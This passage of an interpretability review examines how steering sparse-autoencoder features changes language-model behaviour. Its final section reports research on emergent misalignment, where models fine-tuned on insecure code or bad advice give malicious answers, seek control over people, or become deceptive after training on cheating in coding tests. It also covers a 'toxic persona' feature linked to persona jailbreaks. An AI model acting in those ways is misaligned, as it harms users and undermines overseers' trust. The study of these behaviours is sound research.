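All of these edits took the features well outside their natural range. Templeton and colleagues suspect that they needed such strong clamps because they changed one feature at a time, while on ordinary text several related features would be active together. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", for example, the five most active features are the Golden Gate Bridge feature itself and features for the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases with "Golden Gate", the names of specific bridges, and landmarks.

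On this view, greatly increasing one feature's activity makes up for the missing activity of the other features in its group. This is plausible, and researchers could check it by setting the whole group to ordinary values in an unrelated prompt. Without that test, Che and Li's objection that large edits may work through unused pathways remains unanswered. Interchange would reduce this risk because it uses only values that the feature takes on ordinary prompts.

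However, the size of the edit can't be the whole explanation. Templeton and colleagues took seven cases in which clamping a feature had worked and built a second steering direction for each concept without an SAE, by subtracting the model's average state on one or two texts without the concept from its average state on one or two texts with it. They added each direction at strengths they tuned by hand. In two cases, it steered the model about as well as the feature did. In the other five, including code errors, no strength they tried gave a useful result.

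A large push in a roughly related direction was therefore not always enough. The comparison between the two methods isn't fair, though, because Templeton and colleagues had chosen cases where features worked, and a direction calculated from two or four texts is likely to be noisy.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* chose the bridge feature and the others studied alongside it because they had straightforward interpretations, and it warns that these examples are not representative. The steering strengths also differed: 10× for the bridge, 3× and −5× for code errors, and 5× for addition. If researchers can choose both the feature and the strength after seeing some outputs, a few striking examples can show that the effect of steering sometimes matches a feature's label, but not how often it does.

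The label "Golden Gate Bridge" describes only part of the feature's activity. Claude 3 Opus, a larger Anthropic model, rated about 1,000 passages that activated the feature, from 0 (irrelevant to the bridge) to 3 (a clean match). The strongest activations were nearly all on references to the bridge. Weaker ones were on other monuments, similar bridges and tourist attractions, or on text with no clear connection. Most activations are weak, and by these ratings the median passage that activates the feature is irrelevant to the bridge.

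Templeton and colleagues answer that the largest activations have the most impact on the model's behaviour. This is reasonable at any one token, because the feature's contribution to the state is proportional to its activation. But the model could still use the many weak activations, and clamping the feature to 10× its maximum doesn't show how.

### Measured side effects

Esin Durmus and colleagues tested steering more systematically in Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024). They took 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and political opinion and steered each one with factors between −20 and 20. They measured damage to the model's abilities with MMLU, which tests general knowledge, and PubMedQA, which covers medical research. They measured the intended effects with BBQ, a test for nine kinds of social bias, and with multiple-choice questions about abortion and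 immigration. They sampled ten answers to each question, so small differences are unreliable.

For all 29 features, accuracy on MMLU stayed fairly close to normal at factors between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. Durmus and colleagues refer to the earlier paper for details of the method. If the two papers' factors are on the same scale, the code-error and addition edits lie within this range and the bridge edit lies well outside it.

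The *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (2024) shows how the model completed the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and" at different steering strengths for a feature labelled "gender bias awareness". At 0, the model gave several completions, some with "he" and some with "she". At 5, it used "she" and added a comment about nursing as a historically female profession. At 12, it rambled about women in elementary teaching instead of completing the sentence.

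Even between −5 and 5, the effects were hard to predict. Moving the gender-bias feature from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%, although the feature isn't particularly active on text about age. A feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points, as expected from its label. It also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while a feature that is active on text about immigrants taking jobs from native workers changed that share by only 3.9 points.

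Durmus and colleagues conclude that there is a "disconnect" between the contexts that activate a feature and the behaviour it produces, and that steering may not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes. They chose the features by what activates them, and they see no inherent reason why that should match the features' effects on the output. The gender bias result may also be partly a measurement problem, because a model that keeps bringing up gender can score as more biased even when it is pointing out bias.

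Prompts about abortion also changed the model's answers on immigration, so the anti-abortion feature's similar effect does not necessarily mean that the edit was imprecise. When Durmus and colleagues told the unsteered model to hold generally pro-abortion-rights views, 16.3% of its immigration answers were anti-immigration, compared with 51.45% when they told it to hold generally anti-abortion views. The pattern was inconsistent, since a strongly pro-abortion-rights prompt gave 40.85%. Still, the model seems to connect opinions on the two subjects, perhaps because people often hold them together. The feature may therefore have a broader causal role than its label suggests.

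Some results were more encouraging. Setting a feature for multiple perspectives and balance to 5 reduced the overall bias score by about 3% and the age bias score by 17%, without reducing accuracy on BBQ. But *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), a study of the small model Phi-3 Mini from about the same time, found that steering a feature connected with refusal lowered the model's scores on factual recall and reasoning, and made it refuse harmless requests more often.

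### A replication with open models

Outside researchers could not repeat Anthropic's experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet because its weights are not public. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, instead used the open model Llama 3.1 8B and a public collection of SAEs with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers. Another language model had labelled the features based on texts that activated them. The paper's steering coefficients multiply the feature's direction, not its maximum activation, so a coefficient of 10 is not comparable with 10× in the work on Claude.

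The basic result was confirmed. A coffee feature in layer 18 was active on words such as "espresso" in English, German and Japanese. Steering with this feature at a coefficient of 2 changed the model's continuation of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee. Features for sadness, for lists, and for phrases such as "would have" also changed the output as their labels suggested. Steering worked best in the middle layers. It tended to produce chaotic text in early layers and often had little effect in late ones.

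Other features did not behave as their labels predicted, as these examples from Ronge and colleagues show.

| Label | What activates the feature | Edit | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| References to coffee (layer 29) | The token "coff", including in "coffin" | −20 | "Coffin" disappears from a sentence about a funeral and "casket" appears |
| Exposure to hazards or influential experiences | The word "exposure", including in photography | −10 | "Exposure" disappears from a passage about camera settings |
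| Mentions of tennis | Not tested separately | 1, then 2 | Favourite sport changes from baseball to soccer, then to tennis |
| Pigeons and airborne topics | Text including "Racing Pigeon" | 2, 5 and 10 | Example of a bird changes from hummingbird to American robin |

Ronge and colleagues treat these cases as signs that interpretation and steering are fragile, but the cases involve different kinds of failure. The "coff" and "exposure" features had bad labels, yet their effects matched what activated them. For example, suppressing the feature that responds to "coff" removed a word that begins with "coff". These two cases are evidence against trusting automatic labels, but they also support the idea that what activates a feature can predict its effect.

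The tennis result could be mostly noise. Ronge and colleagues sampled the text with a fixed random seed, and a small shift in the probabilities may be enough to turn baseball into soccer before the edit is strong enough to produce tennis. They also acknowledge that they lacked the resources for a representative sample, so we can't infer from their examples what share of features steer as labelled. The pigeon result is harder to attribute to noise, because the feature changed the model's answer to the same bird at all three strengths, and that bird was not a pigeon.

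## Features that detect a concept without producing it

The mismatch that Durmus and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet is between two roles a feature can have, detecting a concept in the input and making that concept more likely in the output. The base64 feature in the one-layer model does both. In a deep model, a feature can detect a concept without producing it, because detection depends only on the state at one layer, while production also depends on what the later layers do with an edit to that state.

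### Reading a concept and writing it

Part of the gap is simple geometry, which we can see in two dimensions. Suppose a model's state carries two quantities: s, how French the text is, and n, how formal it is. The model writes French along (1, 0) and formality along (1, 1), so the state is

$$x = s\,(1,0) + n\,(1,1) = (s+n,\; n)$$

A text with s = 3 and n = 2 has the state (5, 2). The first number is a poor detector of French, because a less French but more formal text could also give 5. To read s exactly, we have to subtract the second number from the first, which is the same as taking the dot product with the direction (1, −1). Here that gives 5 − 2 = 3.

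If we steer with this perfect detector by adding (1, −1) to the state, we get (6, 1). This is the state of a text with s = 5 and n = 1, so we have raised French by 2 and lowered formality by 1. To raise French alone, we would have to add (1, 0), the direction that made a poor detector. The detector needs its −1 to cancel out formality, but adding that −1 to the state lowers formality.

An SAE can handle this case with encoder weights of (1, −1) and a decoder direction of (1, 0). *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) makes this point about SAEs, drawing on a 2014 paper by Haufe and colleagues about linear models of brain data. A linear probe has no decoder, so a researcher who steers with a probe's weights adds the detector itself.

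Even a clean edit can fail if later layers don't use what it changes. Suppose we add a third number to the state, making it (s + n, n, s), and the later layers use only that number to choose the output's language. The directions (1, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) both read s perfectly, but only adding the second changes the language. The two directions are at right angles to each other, and we can't learn which one will steer the output from how well each detects French.

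### Input scores and output scores

*SAEs Are Good for Steering*, from May 2025, proposes one score for detecting a concept and another for producing it. Both scores use the logit lens, a shortcut that calculates a feature's logit weights as if there were no layers between the feature and the output. The 20 tokens with the highest weights form the feature's token list.

To compute the input score, the researchers took 20 to 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature and noted the token with the highest activation in each. The score is the fraction of these tokens that are on the feature's list.

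For the output score, they gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raised the feature by ten times the highest activation of any feature on that prompt. They then took the token on the list that the model ranked highest as its next token and calculated

$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}, \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

where p is the token's probability, r is its rank and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. For any likely token, r/|V| is close to zero, so the score is roughly the rise in probability.

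One feature in layer 22 has a list of words for "hair", an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At moderate strength, it made the model continue "She saw a" with text about a girl whose hair was a mess. The "_primary" feature that made the model repeat "school" has nearly the opposite scores, 0.82 for input and 0.000005 for output.

The researchers scored 100 random features from each layer of two open Google models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. In the first half of each model, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. This pattern was reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in the layers between. Few features scored highly on both.

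A likely explanation is that early features mostly describe the current token, which later layers use to predict the next one. If we add the information that the current word is "primary" to an early layer, the model predicts "school". The few features with two high scores fit this explanation. One has "contact" at the top of its list, and steering with it made the model repeat "lenses".

However, a feature can detect a concept and still have a low input score, because the score is high only if the feature responds to the same tokens that its direction would promote. The one-layer model's feature for "the" in mathematical text, for example, would probably get a low score, because it responds to "the" but promotes words such as "denominator". The input score also misses concepts that no short list of tokens can express, which may be why both scores are low in the middle layers.

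The output score helps to choose features for steering. Without selection, the model wrote 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from a feature's list in each short continuation. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised this to between 1.1 and 1.4, while discarding features at random made no significant difference. Features in later layers gave about 0.8 without selection by score, so part of the gain comes from depth. The test is also somewhat circular, since the output score and the measure of success both use the same list of tokens.

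### The AxBench dispute

The benchmark *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) provides a more independent test. It compares SAE steering with prompting, fine-tuning and other ways of making a model write about a given concept. A language model gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer rated 0 on any of them gets 0 overall.

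The table gives average scores for Gemma 2 9B. The first six rows are the original results, and the last two come from *SAEs Are Good for Steering*.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model to include the concept | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT (a trained edit to the internal state) | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA (small trained additions to the weights) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction learned per concept) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
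| Difference between average states with and without the concept | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE features | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, repeated without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Wu and colleagues concluded that even simple baselines outperform SAEs. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* attributes this result to poorly chosen features, and claims that selecting features by output score improves performance two- to threefold. That claim compares the last row with Wu and colleagues' original SAE scores. When the researchers repeated the experiment with unselected features, those features scored higher than in the original, which they suggest may be due to different instructions or an unstable judge. Compared with this repeat, selection raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and by only 21% at layer 31.

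Selecting features also removes concepts from the average, because each feature in the benchmark is paired with the concept it should produce. The scores for prompting and LoRA still cover the full set. The result therefore shows that some features steer well and that a test that takes little compute can find them, but not that SAEs can steer towards any concept as well as LoRA can.

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen instead blamed the feature labels, which the original experiment had taken from automatic descriptions on Neuronpedia, a public database. They ran posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums through Gemma 2 9B and labelled each feature with the user-chosen tag, such as "baseball", that its activity best predicted. They also tuned the steering strength separately for each feature, whereas Wu and colleagues had used one value for all.

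The result is more modest than their full title, which claims that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines". On several forums, SAE steering came close to the published LoRA score, well above steering with the difference between average states but still below prompting. The concepts, layers and SAEs all differed from those in the original benchmark, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Simple tags may also be easier targets than Neuronpedia's descriptions, since prompting scored higher with them too. Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with its public SAEs.

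Some of their examples show that a high score can be only loosely related to useful control. With an alcohol feature turned up, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French, then warned against excessive drinking, and scored 1.5 out of 2. With an ornithology feature turned up, it described Walt Disney as starting life as a "mousey-looking bird", and the judge scored it 0 on including the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage".

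Removing the output score from their selection made only a modest difference. Features they had chosen by what activates them mostly produced the matching concept, although *SAEs Are Good for Steering* found that activations were of little help in finding good features. The kind of concept may explain this disagreement. A post about baseball usually stays on that topic, so we would expect a baseball feature to be active before baseball words as well as after them, like the base64 feature. We would not expect this of a feature for a single word, because a word rarely follows itself.

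AxBench tests how useful a feature is for steering. A feature that scores badly may still be important to the model's computation, particularly if it does something other than promote one concept.

### Value-like and pointer-like features

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) describe features of this kind in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. They borrow two terms from programming, where a value is a piece of data and a pointer stores the location of a value. A value-like feature carries fixed information, such as a city's country, while a pointer-like feature supports an operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, whatever that word is.

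A feature that helps the model copy words from its prompt might make "apple" more likely in one prompt and "car" more likely in another. Because the feature doesn't promote any particular token or topic, steering by adding its direction on an unrelated prompt may have no recognisable effect.

Hoang and colleagues looked for pointer-like features by giving Gemma 2 2B four tasks in which the answer depends on the prompt. In one, the prompt contains a random sequence of words and later repeats its beginning, and the model has to supply the word that came next the first time. The others involve looking up labels, completing rules about invented categories and translating words. They kept the features that were active on at least 90% of the prompts, whatever the words were. This left 4 to 78 of about 65,000 features, depending on the task and the type of SAE.

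They then ablated each set of features at the last token of prompts that the model had answered correctly. In one SAE, removing nine features for the label task lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine control features with similar activity lowered it to 93.6% on average. Accuracy fell further than in the controls for all twelve combinations of task and SAE, but the difference was sometimes small. In another SAE, accuracy on the copying task fell to 95.7%, compared with 98.3% for the controls. These results are good evidence that the model uses the features as a group, but they don't show how much any one feature contributes.

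For value-like features, they used a test that exchanges information between prompts about different cities, and selected features that together could change the model's answer about a city's country. They then measured how consistent each feature's effect was in both groups. For a given feature, they ablated it in up to 64 prompts and recorded the change in every logit each time. After scaling each list of changes to length 1 (v₁, v₂ and so on), they took the average similarity between pairs:

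$$C = \frac{1}{m(m-1)} \sum_{j \neq k} v_j \cdot v_k$$

where m is the number of prompts. If ablation always moves the logits in the same direction, C is 1. In the example of copying, the changes for "apple" and "car" involve different tokens, so C is close to 0.

Only 3 of the 239 pointer-like features, and 25 of the 10,632 value-like features with enough data, had one consistent effect. Depending on the SAE, 14% to 36% of value-like features had effects that varied within a small number of directions, compared with 3 of the 239 pointer-like features. For example, removing a feature for France might raise the logits of other countries in one sentence and of languages in another.

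The evidence for a difference between the groups is limited. The researchers chose one group because it was active on nearly every prompt and the other because it changed an answer about countries, so the contrast could partly reflect these criteria. Most features in both groups also fell into no clear category, and all the results come from one layer of one small model. The ablations still show that a feature can matter to the output without having a fixed effect that a researcher could use to steer the model.

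### JSON formatting and invented entities

Refusing to answer questions about things that don't exist is a harder test, because detection is nearly perfect and we can say exactly what the output should be. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) compares this behaviour with a much simpler one, formatting JSON, a standard format for structured data. The experiments used directions built without an SAE, mostly in Gemma 2 2B.

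When asked for JSON, the model always put three backticks before it, which mark a block of code. Galeone and colleagues took the unembedding matrix's row for an opening brace, the first character of the JSON, and subtracted the row for the backticks. This direction separated prompts that led to backticks from prompts that led to JSON without them. Adding it in layers 20 to 25 removed the backticks in every test and left the answers correct, while none of 100 random directions had any effect.

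One direction therefore had both roles. But Galeone and colleagues built it from the two tokens the model was choosing between and added it in the last layers, so it was almost bound to affect that choice. It detects a decision the model has nearly made. When they instead built a direction from the model's internal states on the two kinds of prompt, it was nearly perpendicular to the first.

For the other behaviour, they asked about 50 invented entities ("What is the capital of Norlandia?") and 50 real ones. The model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented entities. Yet from layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated invented entities from real ones perfectly, with an AUC of 1. AUC is the probability that the probe gives a random invented entity a higher score than a random real one.

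The table shows how several directions performed in the two roles. Two come from lists of words that often begin an answer, such as "Unfortunately" as opposed to "The".

| Direction or feature | How well it detects invented entities | What happens when it is added |
|---|---|---|
| Average state for invented entities minus average for real ones | AUC of 1 | Fewer refusals |
| An SAE feature in layer 22 | Active on 88% of invented and 0% of real entities | No change in refusals, at up to 50 times its strength |
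| Cautious minus confident opening words | AUC of about 1 | Made-up answers fall from about 70% to 40% |
| Refusing minus complying words | AUC of about 0.7 | On 20 questions, the part at right angles to the row above raises refusals from 60% to 80% |

The features in the top two rows clearly detect a concept without producing it. Adding the first direction had the opposite of the desired effect. A difference between averages contains everything that distinguishes the two sets of prompts, including their wording, so it may not isolate the model's representation of an entity as unfamiliar. The SAE feature's failure applies only to that feature, since other researchers have found an unknown-entity feature that changes refusals when steered.

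#### The angle between the directions

Galeone and colleagues treat the third direction as the detector and the fourth as the control. The cosine similarity between them is 0.12, an angle of about 83°. Across four models from three families, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, it ranged from 0.12 to 0.20. Two random directions in Gemma 2 2B would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. They take the small but consistent value as a sign that language models separate detecting from acting.

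The similar values in the four models may come more from the word lists than from how the models work. Both directions add the row for "I" and subtract the row for "The", while one adds the row for "It" and the other subtracts it. If all the rows had the same length and were at right angles, this overlap would give a cosine of 0.11. Real rows don't meet these conditions exactly, so this figure is only a rough guide.

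Galeone and colleagues also tried to combine the two directions. They started from the detector and rotated it towards the control by an angle θ:

$$d(\theta) = \cos\theta \; d_{\text{detect}} + \sin\theta \; d_{\perp}$$

The vector d⊥ is the part of the control direction at right angles to the detector. At 15°, the mixture is 0.97 times the detector plus 0.26 times d⊥. Adding this mixture raised refusals from 40% to 73% on new questions with obviously invented names, and from 13% to 60% on subtler ones, such as "Who signed the Treaty of Valmora?" The model wrongly refused only one of 55 real questions.

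This is a useful partial fix, but the evidence that the rotation matters is weak. The test on the new questions compared the rotated direction only with no steering, not with the unrotated detector. In an earlier test with 20 invented entities, the detector alone produced 85% refusals, the 15° mixture 90% and d⊥ alone 80%. These results differ by only one or two questions, so the detector may have steered about as well as the rotated direction.

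The paper warns against using the cosine between the detector and the control to predict whether a behaviour can be steered. Llama 3.2 1B has a cosine of 0.20 and refused every question about invented entities, while Gemma 2 2B has a similar cosine and usually made up an answer. When the researchers built the detector for JSON formatting from internal states, its cosine with the control was also near chance, although that behaviour was easy to steer. They also found two nearly perfect detectors of invented entities whose cosine with each other was only 0.11, like the two perfect detectors of French in the three-number example. There is therefore no single detection direction to compare with the control, so researchers have to test whether a behaviour can be steered by steering the model.

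### Gains, losses and risk

*Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) describes a direction in Gemma 3 4B that carries the right information but fails to steer the model in a decision task. People tend to take more risk after a loss on paper, such as a fall in the price of shares they still hold, than after a loss they have realised by selling. Walsh and Barkett looked for this distinction in the model using 756 pairs of prompts that differed in whether an outcome was still open or settled. They computed the direction as the difference between the model's average states at layer 18 for the two kinds of prompt. It also separated the two kinds in new examples written by another language model.

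They then added the direction while the model decided how much to bet, from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs, and how risky a slot machine to choose. Pushing towards "realised" at four strengths raised the average bet by 7 to 15 francs. Pushing the other way raised it by 12 francs. The median change was zero in every case. If the direction controlled the bets, pushing the other way should have lowered them.

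Results without steering support the same conclusion. Across all prompts, a stronger "realised" signal was associated with larger bets, but the relationship disappeared when Walsh and Barkett controlled for differences between prompts. Within matched pairs, the difference in the signal correlated at only 0.07 with the difference in bets and 0.001 with the difference in the choice of risk.

Steering with this direction had little effect even on an easier task, classifying outcomes as "paper" or "realised". Pushing towards "realised" raised the share of "realised" answers only from 14% to 20%, and accuracy stayed near chance. This weakens the steering result, because the direction may be a poor way of writing the distinction into the model's state, rather than a good one that has no effect on the betting decision. The comparison also left out about a quarter of the answers, which could not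 be matched and scored. The study establishes that this direction detects whether an outcome is settled but does not give reliable control over risk-taking.

### The dispute over reasoning features

All these comparisons depend on knowing what a feature detects, and for abstract concepts we may not know. Several papers from 2025 report SAE features for reasoning. A common method is to find features that are much more active on worked solutions than on ordinary text. But worked solutions also contain more words such as "wait" and "let", and this method would also select a feature that responds to those words.

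Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, argue that SAEs are particularly likely to pick up such cues. In their simplified model, a reasoning text has a fixed cue, such as "wait", along one direction, and the rest of what makes it reasoning varies across many other directions. The penalty that makes an SAE sparse shrinks every coefficient by a fixed amount and sets small ones to zero. Suppose the cue and the varied part both have size 1, but the varied part is spread over 100 directions, so it is typically about 0.1 in each. If the penalty shrinks every coefficient by 0.2, the cue survives at 0.8, but by their theorem at most 5.4% of the varied part's squared size survives. This explains how the problem could arise, though real SAEs learn their directions during training and may not behave this way.

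Ma and colleagues tested the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each feature, they inserted a few of the words that most strongly activated it into ordinary text. This made between 45% and 90% of the features significantly more active, depending on the combination.

That range includes small effects and uses, for each feature, the most effective of several ways of inserting the words. Large effects were less common, occurring for 23% to 66% of the features in the 14 combinations that used Gemma 3 models and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. A sizeable share of the supposed reasoning features are therefore mostly word detectors, but the inserted words do not fully explain the others.

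Gemini 3 Pro, a language model, looked for counterexamples for 248 features that had passed the first test. For each feature, it wrote texts that contained no reasoning but were meant to activate the feature, and it reworded passages of reasoning so that the feature would stay inactive. None of the features passed this second test. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

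This standard is demanding because a feature has to stay active however the reasoning is phrased, and no single feature may be able to do this, even in a model that reasons well. Ma and colleagues accept that reasoning might be spread over many features, or that one feature might mix a verbal cue with some aspect of reasoning. Their results are evidence against calling these individual features detectors of reasoning, but they don't show whether SAEs capture reasoning in some other form.

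The tests also provide little evidence about whether these features produce reasoning. Some papers that claim to have found reasoning features report that steering with them makes a model reason for longer. When Ma and colleagues steered with only three features, accuracy on two sets of hard questions fell or stayed the same. On one set, steering with the first feature lowered accuracy from 37.9% to 13.6%. A drop like this could mean that the feature matters for reasoning or that strong steering damaged the model.

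A feature that responds only to the word "wait" could still affect reasoning. If it makes the model write "wait" more often, the model may then check its work, because its earlier output is part of its input. The feature would then help cause longer reasoning without detecting it. Ma and colleagues point out that simple wording changes alone can improve results on such questions. To show that a feature does more than supply a word, researchers would have to compare steering with inserting "wait" into the text by hand.

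## Persona features and misaligned behaviour after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. If this changes the model's behaviour, researchers can find the features that changed with it and then test them by steering.

OpenAI used this approach to study emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4o on answers that contained insecure code, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. It did so at a rate of 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026). The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course. Training on bad advice can also cause emergent misalignment. OpenAI's *Toward understanding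 and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o trained on wrong advice about car maintenance, which suggested a bank robbery when asked for quick ways to make money.

### Ranking features by how much they change

To explain this, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, the version that exists before training as an assistant. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 44 questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. For each feature, they averaged the activation over all tokens and took the difference:

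$$\Delta_i = \bar f_i^{\;\text{fine-tuned}} - \bar f_i^{\;\text{original}}$$

Both models read the same text, so any difference must come from the fine-tuning.

Wang and colleagues ranked the features by their average rise across nine misaligned models. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000, kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment, tuned the steering strength for each, and ended with ten. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, was #10, meaning it had the tenth-largest rise. None of the nine features that rose more is among the final ten, so the size of the rise is useful for making a shortlist but is a poor measure of a feature's effect.

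### What the toxic persona feature responds to

In ordinary text, the feature responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. OpenAI's examples include German airmen laughing about their attacks in the Second World War and a scheming character in Harry Potter fan fiction. In chatbot conversations, the feature responds to jailbreaks (prompts that try to make a model ignore its rules), particularly those that ask the model to play a character without limits. The feature's highest activation in a prompt separates these "persona jailbreaks" from ordinary instructions with an AUC of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with an AUC of 0.93.

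Steering with the feature makes GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. The feature therefore both detects and produces this kind of speech, probably because, as with the base64 feature, text in a villain's voice usually continues in that voice.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues may also explain why fine-tuning makes the feature more active. They steered the original model with the feature and measured how well the model then predicted the answers in each training dataset. Prediction improved on all the datasets of incorrect advice and got worse on almost all those of correct advice. Making the feature more active can therefore reduce the loss during training on bad advice, and the feature then affects answers on other subjects too.

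### Raising and lowering the feature

The misalignment score is the percentage of answers that a grading model judges malicious or unethical. Before calculating it, Wang and colleagues resampled answers that were incoherent, absurd, off-topic or refusals. When they added the toxic persona direction at every token, the original GPT-4o gave misaligned answers, and the score increased with the strength of the edit. For example, when the steered model was offered one wish, its answer was unlimited control over everyone's lives.

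Strong steering also damaged the model, and OpenAI notes that some steered answers were incoherent or ended abruptly. Wang and colleagues therefore steered each feature at the highest strength that kept incoherent answers to 10% or less. This limit makes it unlikely that the malicious answers were just a result of the damage, although models fine-tuned on bad advice gave misaligned answers with little loss of coherence.

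Subtracting the direction from misaligned models reduced their misalignment scores. OpenAI describes the suppression as almost complete for the model trained on insecure code and less complete for the one trained on bad legal advice. This is a useful check because Wang and colleagues had selected the features mainly by the effect of increasing them in the original model.

The design improves on the steering experiments with Claude 3 Sonnet because fine-tuning had already produced the behaviour without steering. The feature's activation rose with the behaviour, and increasing or decreasing that activation changed the behaviour as predicted. Across the subjects tested, the rise in feature #10's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. These results would be hard to explain if the feature had no connection to the behaviour.

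### Whether the natural rise is large enough

But these results do not show that fine-tuning raises the feature enough to make the model misaligned. Wang and colleagues chose the steering strengths for their effects on the output, not to match how much fine-tuning had raised the feature.

A rough calculation suggests that the edits were large. The SAE allows 64 active features per token. If all 64 contributed equally and at right angles to one another, each would contribute a vector 0.125 times as long as the model's state. The first round of steering added a vector about three times that size, 0.4 times the state's typical length, at every token. Real features contribute unequal amounts, so the toxic persona feature could exceed 0.125 on some tokens, but it would have to be unusually active to match the edit.

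In three of Wang and colleagues' experiments, the feature was more active than normal while the model showed little or no misalignment:

- When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the feature rose substantially but the misalignment score stayed at 0%.
- GPT-4o also scored 0% after training on examples of cheating in coding tests, although the feature rose and the model became more deceptive on other evaluations.
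- After further training on correct health advice, a model misaligned by insecure code fell to a score of 0.5%, but the feature did not return to its original level.

Wang and colleagues reasonably suggest using the feature as an early warning, since it can rise before the misalignment score does. The same results show that the feature can rise somewhat without producing the malicious answers that the score counts. Those answers may appear only when the feature passes a certain level, or only when other features change too.

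Lowering the feature raises a similar problem. Wang and colleagues subtracted as much of the direction as the limit on incoherence allowed, which may have pushed the feature well below its level in the original model. A formal test of sufficiency or use would instead set the feature to the value it has in the other model.

### Other features that steer misalignment

The other nine features in the final set respond mostly to sarcasm, satire and fiction, and they steer the model towards different kinds of misbehaviour. The toxic persona feature makes the model recommend illegal acts more often but doesn't increase factual errors, while feature #31, for sarcasm and satire, does. No single feature reproduces any fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour. The toxic persona feature may therefore be the strongest single feature for steering GPT-4o towards misalignment without being the only cause.

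OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, from December 2025, examined the features that became less active after fine-tuning. The feature whose activity fell most, #-1, is most active on the token just before the assistant's answer begins. Raising it reduced the misalignment score to below 1% in every misaligned model tested, with less than 1% of answers incoherent. However, many of the features that best restored alignment had little effect when the researchers lowered them in the original model.

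An edit can therefore remove misalignment by strengthening a feature that opposes it, even if losing that feature would not have caused the misalignment. This makes suppressing a behaviour weaker evidence about what caused it. Subtracting the toxic persona direction might similarly override the effects of other changes from fine-tuning.

Ranking features by change can also miss important ones. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) instead used attribution, as Templeton and colleagues had done for the addition feature. They estimated how much less likely a whole answer would become if the state returned to its average value along the feature's direction. They did this for 35 pairs of one model's aligned and misaligned answers to the same prompts, then took the difference within each pair.

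Selecting the 100 features with the largest differences in attribution yielded more that could steer the model towards or away from misalignment than selecting the 100 with the largest changes in activation. The strongest in either set was a "provocative" feature that responds to heated political argument. Raising it increased misalignment by 53 percentage points in a model that had shown none. It was also the strongest at making a model inappropriately validate a user's beliefs, so it doesn't seem specific to malicious characters.

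The word "persona" may be misleading. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* compares models fine-tuned on insecure code with unmodified models told to play toxic characters. The fine-tuned models' ratings clustered near the top of the scale, a markedly different pattern from the role-played answers. This suggests that fine-tuning does more than make the model play a toxic character, though it doesn't contradict the steering results.

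### Replication in open-weight models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four open models with public SAEs. They compared models fine-tuned on harmful advice with models fine-tuned on good advice about the same subject, to exclude changes caused by the subject alone. In all four, fine-tuning on harmful advice raised features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and lowered features for refusals and the assistant's identity.

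The researchers selected about 30 features per model by their labels, mostly from the 200 with the largest rises or falls. About 20% of these features caused misalignment when raised in the aligned model. For comparison, the researchers steered three of the models with 50 features each, chosen at random from the shortlist of those that had changed most. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers. For steering, this is the average of each feature's best result with at most 10% of answers incoherent.

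| Model | After fine-tuning on harmful advice | Selected features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.9–27.1% | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20.7–26.7% | 3.28% | 0.20% |
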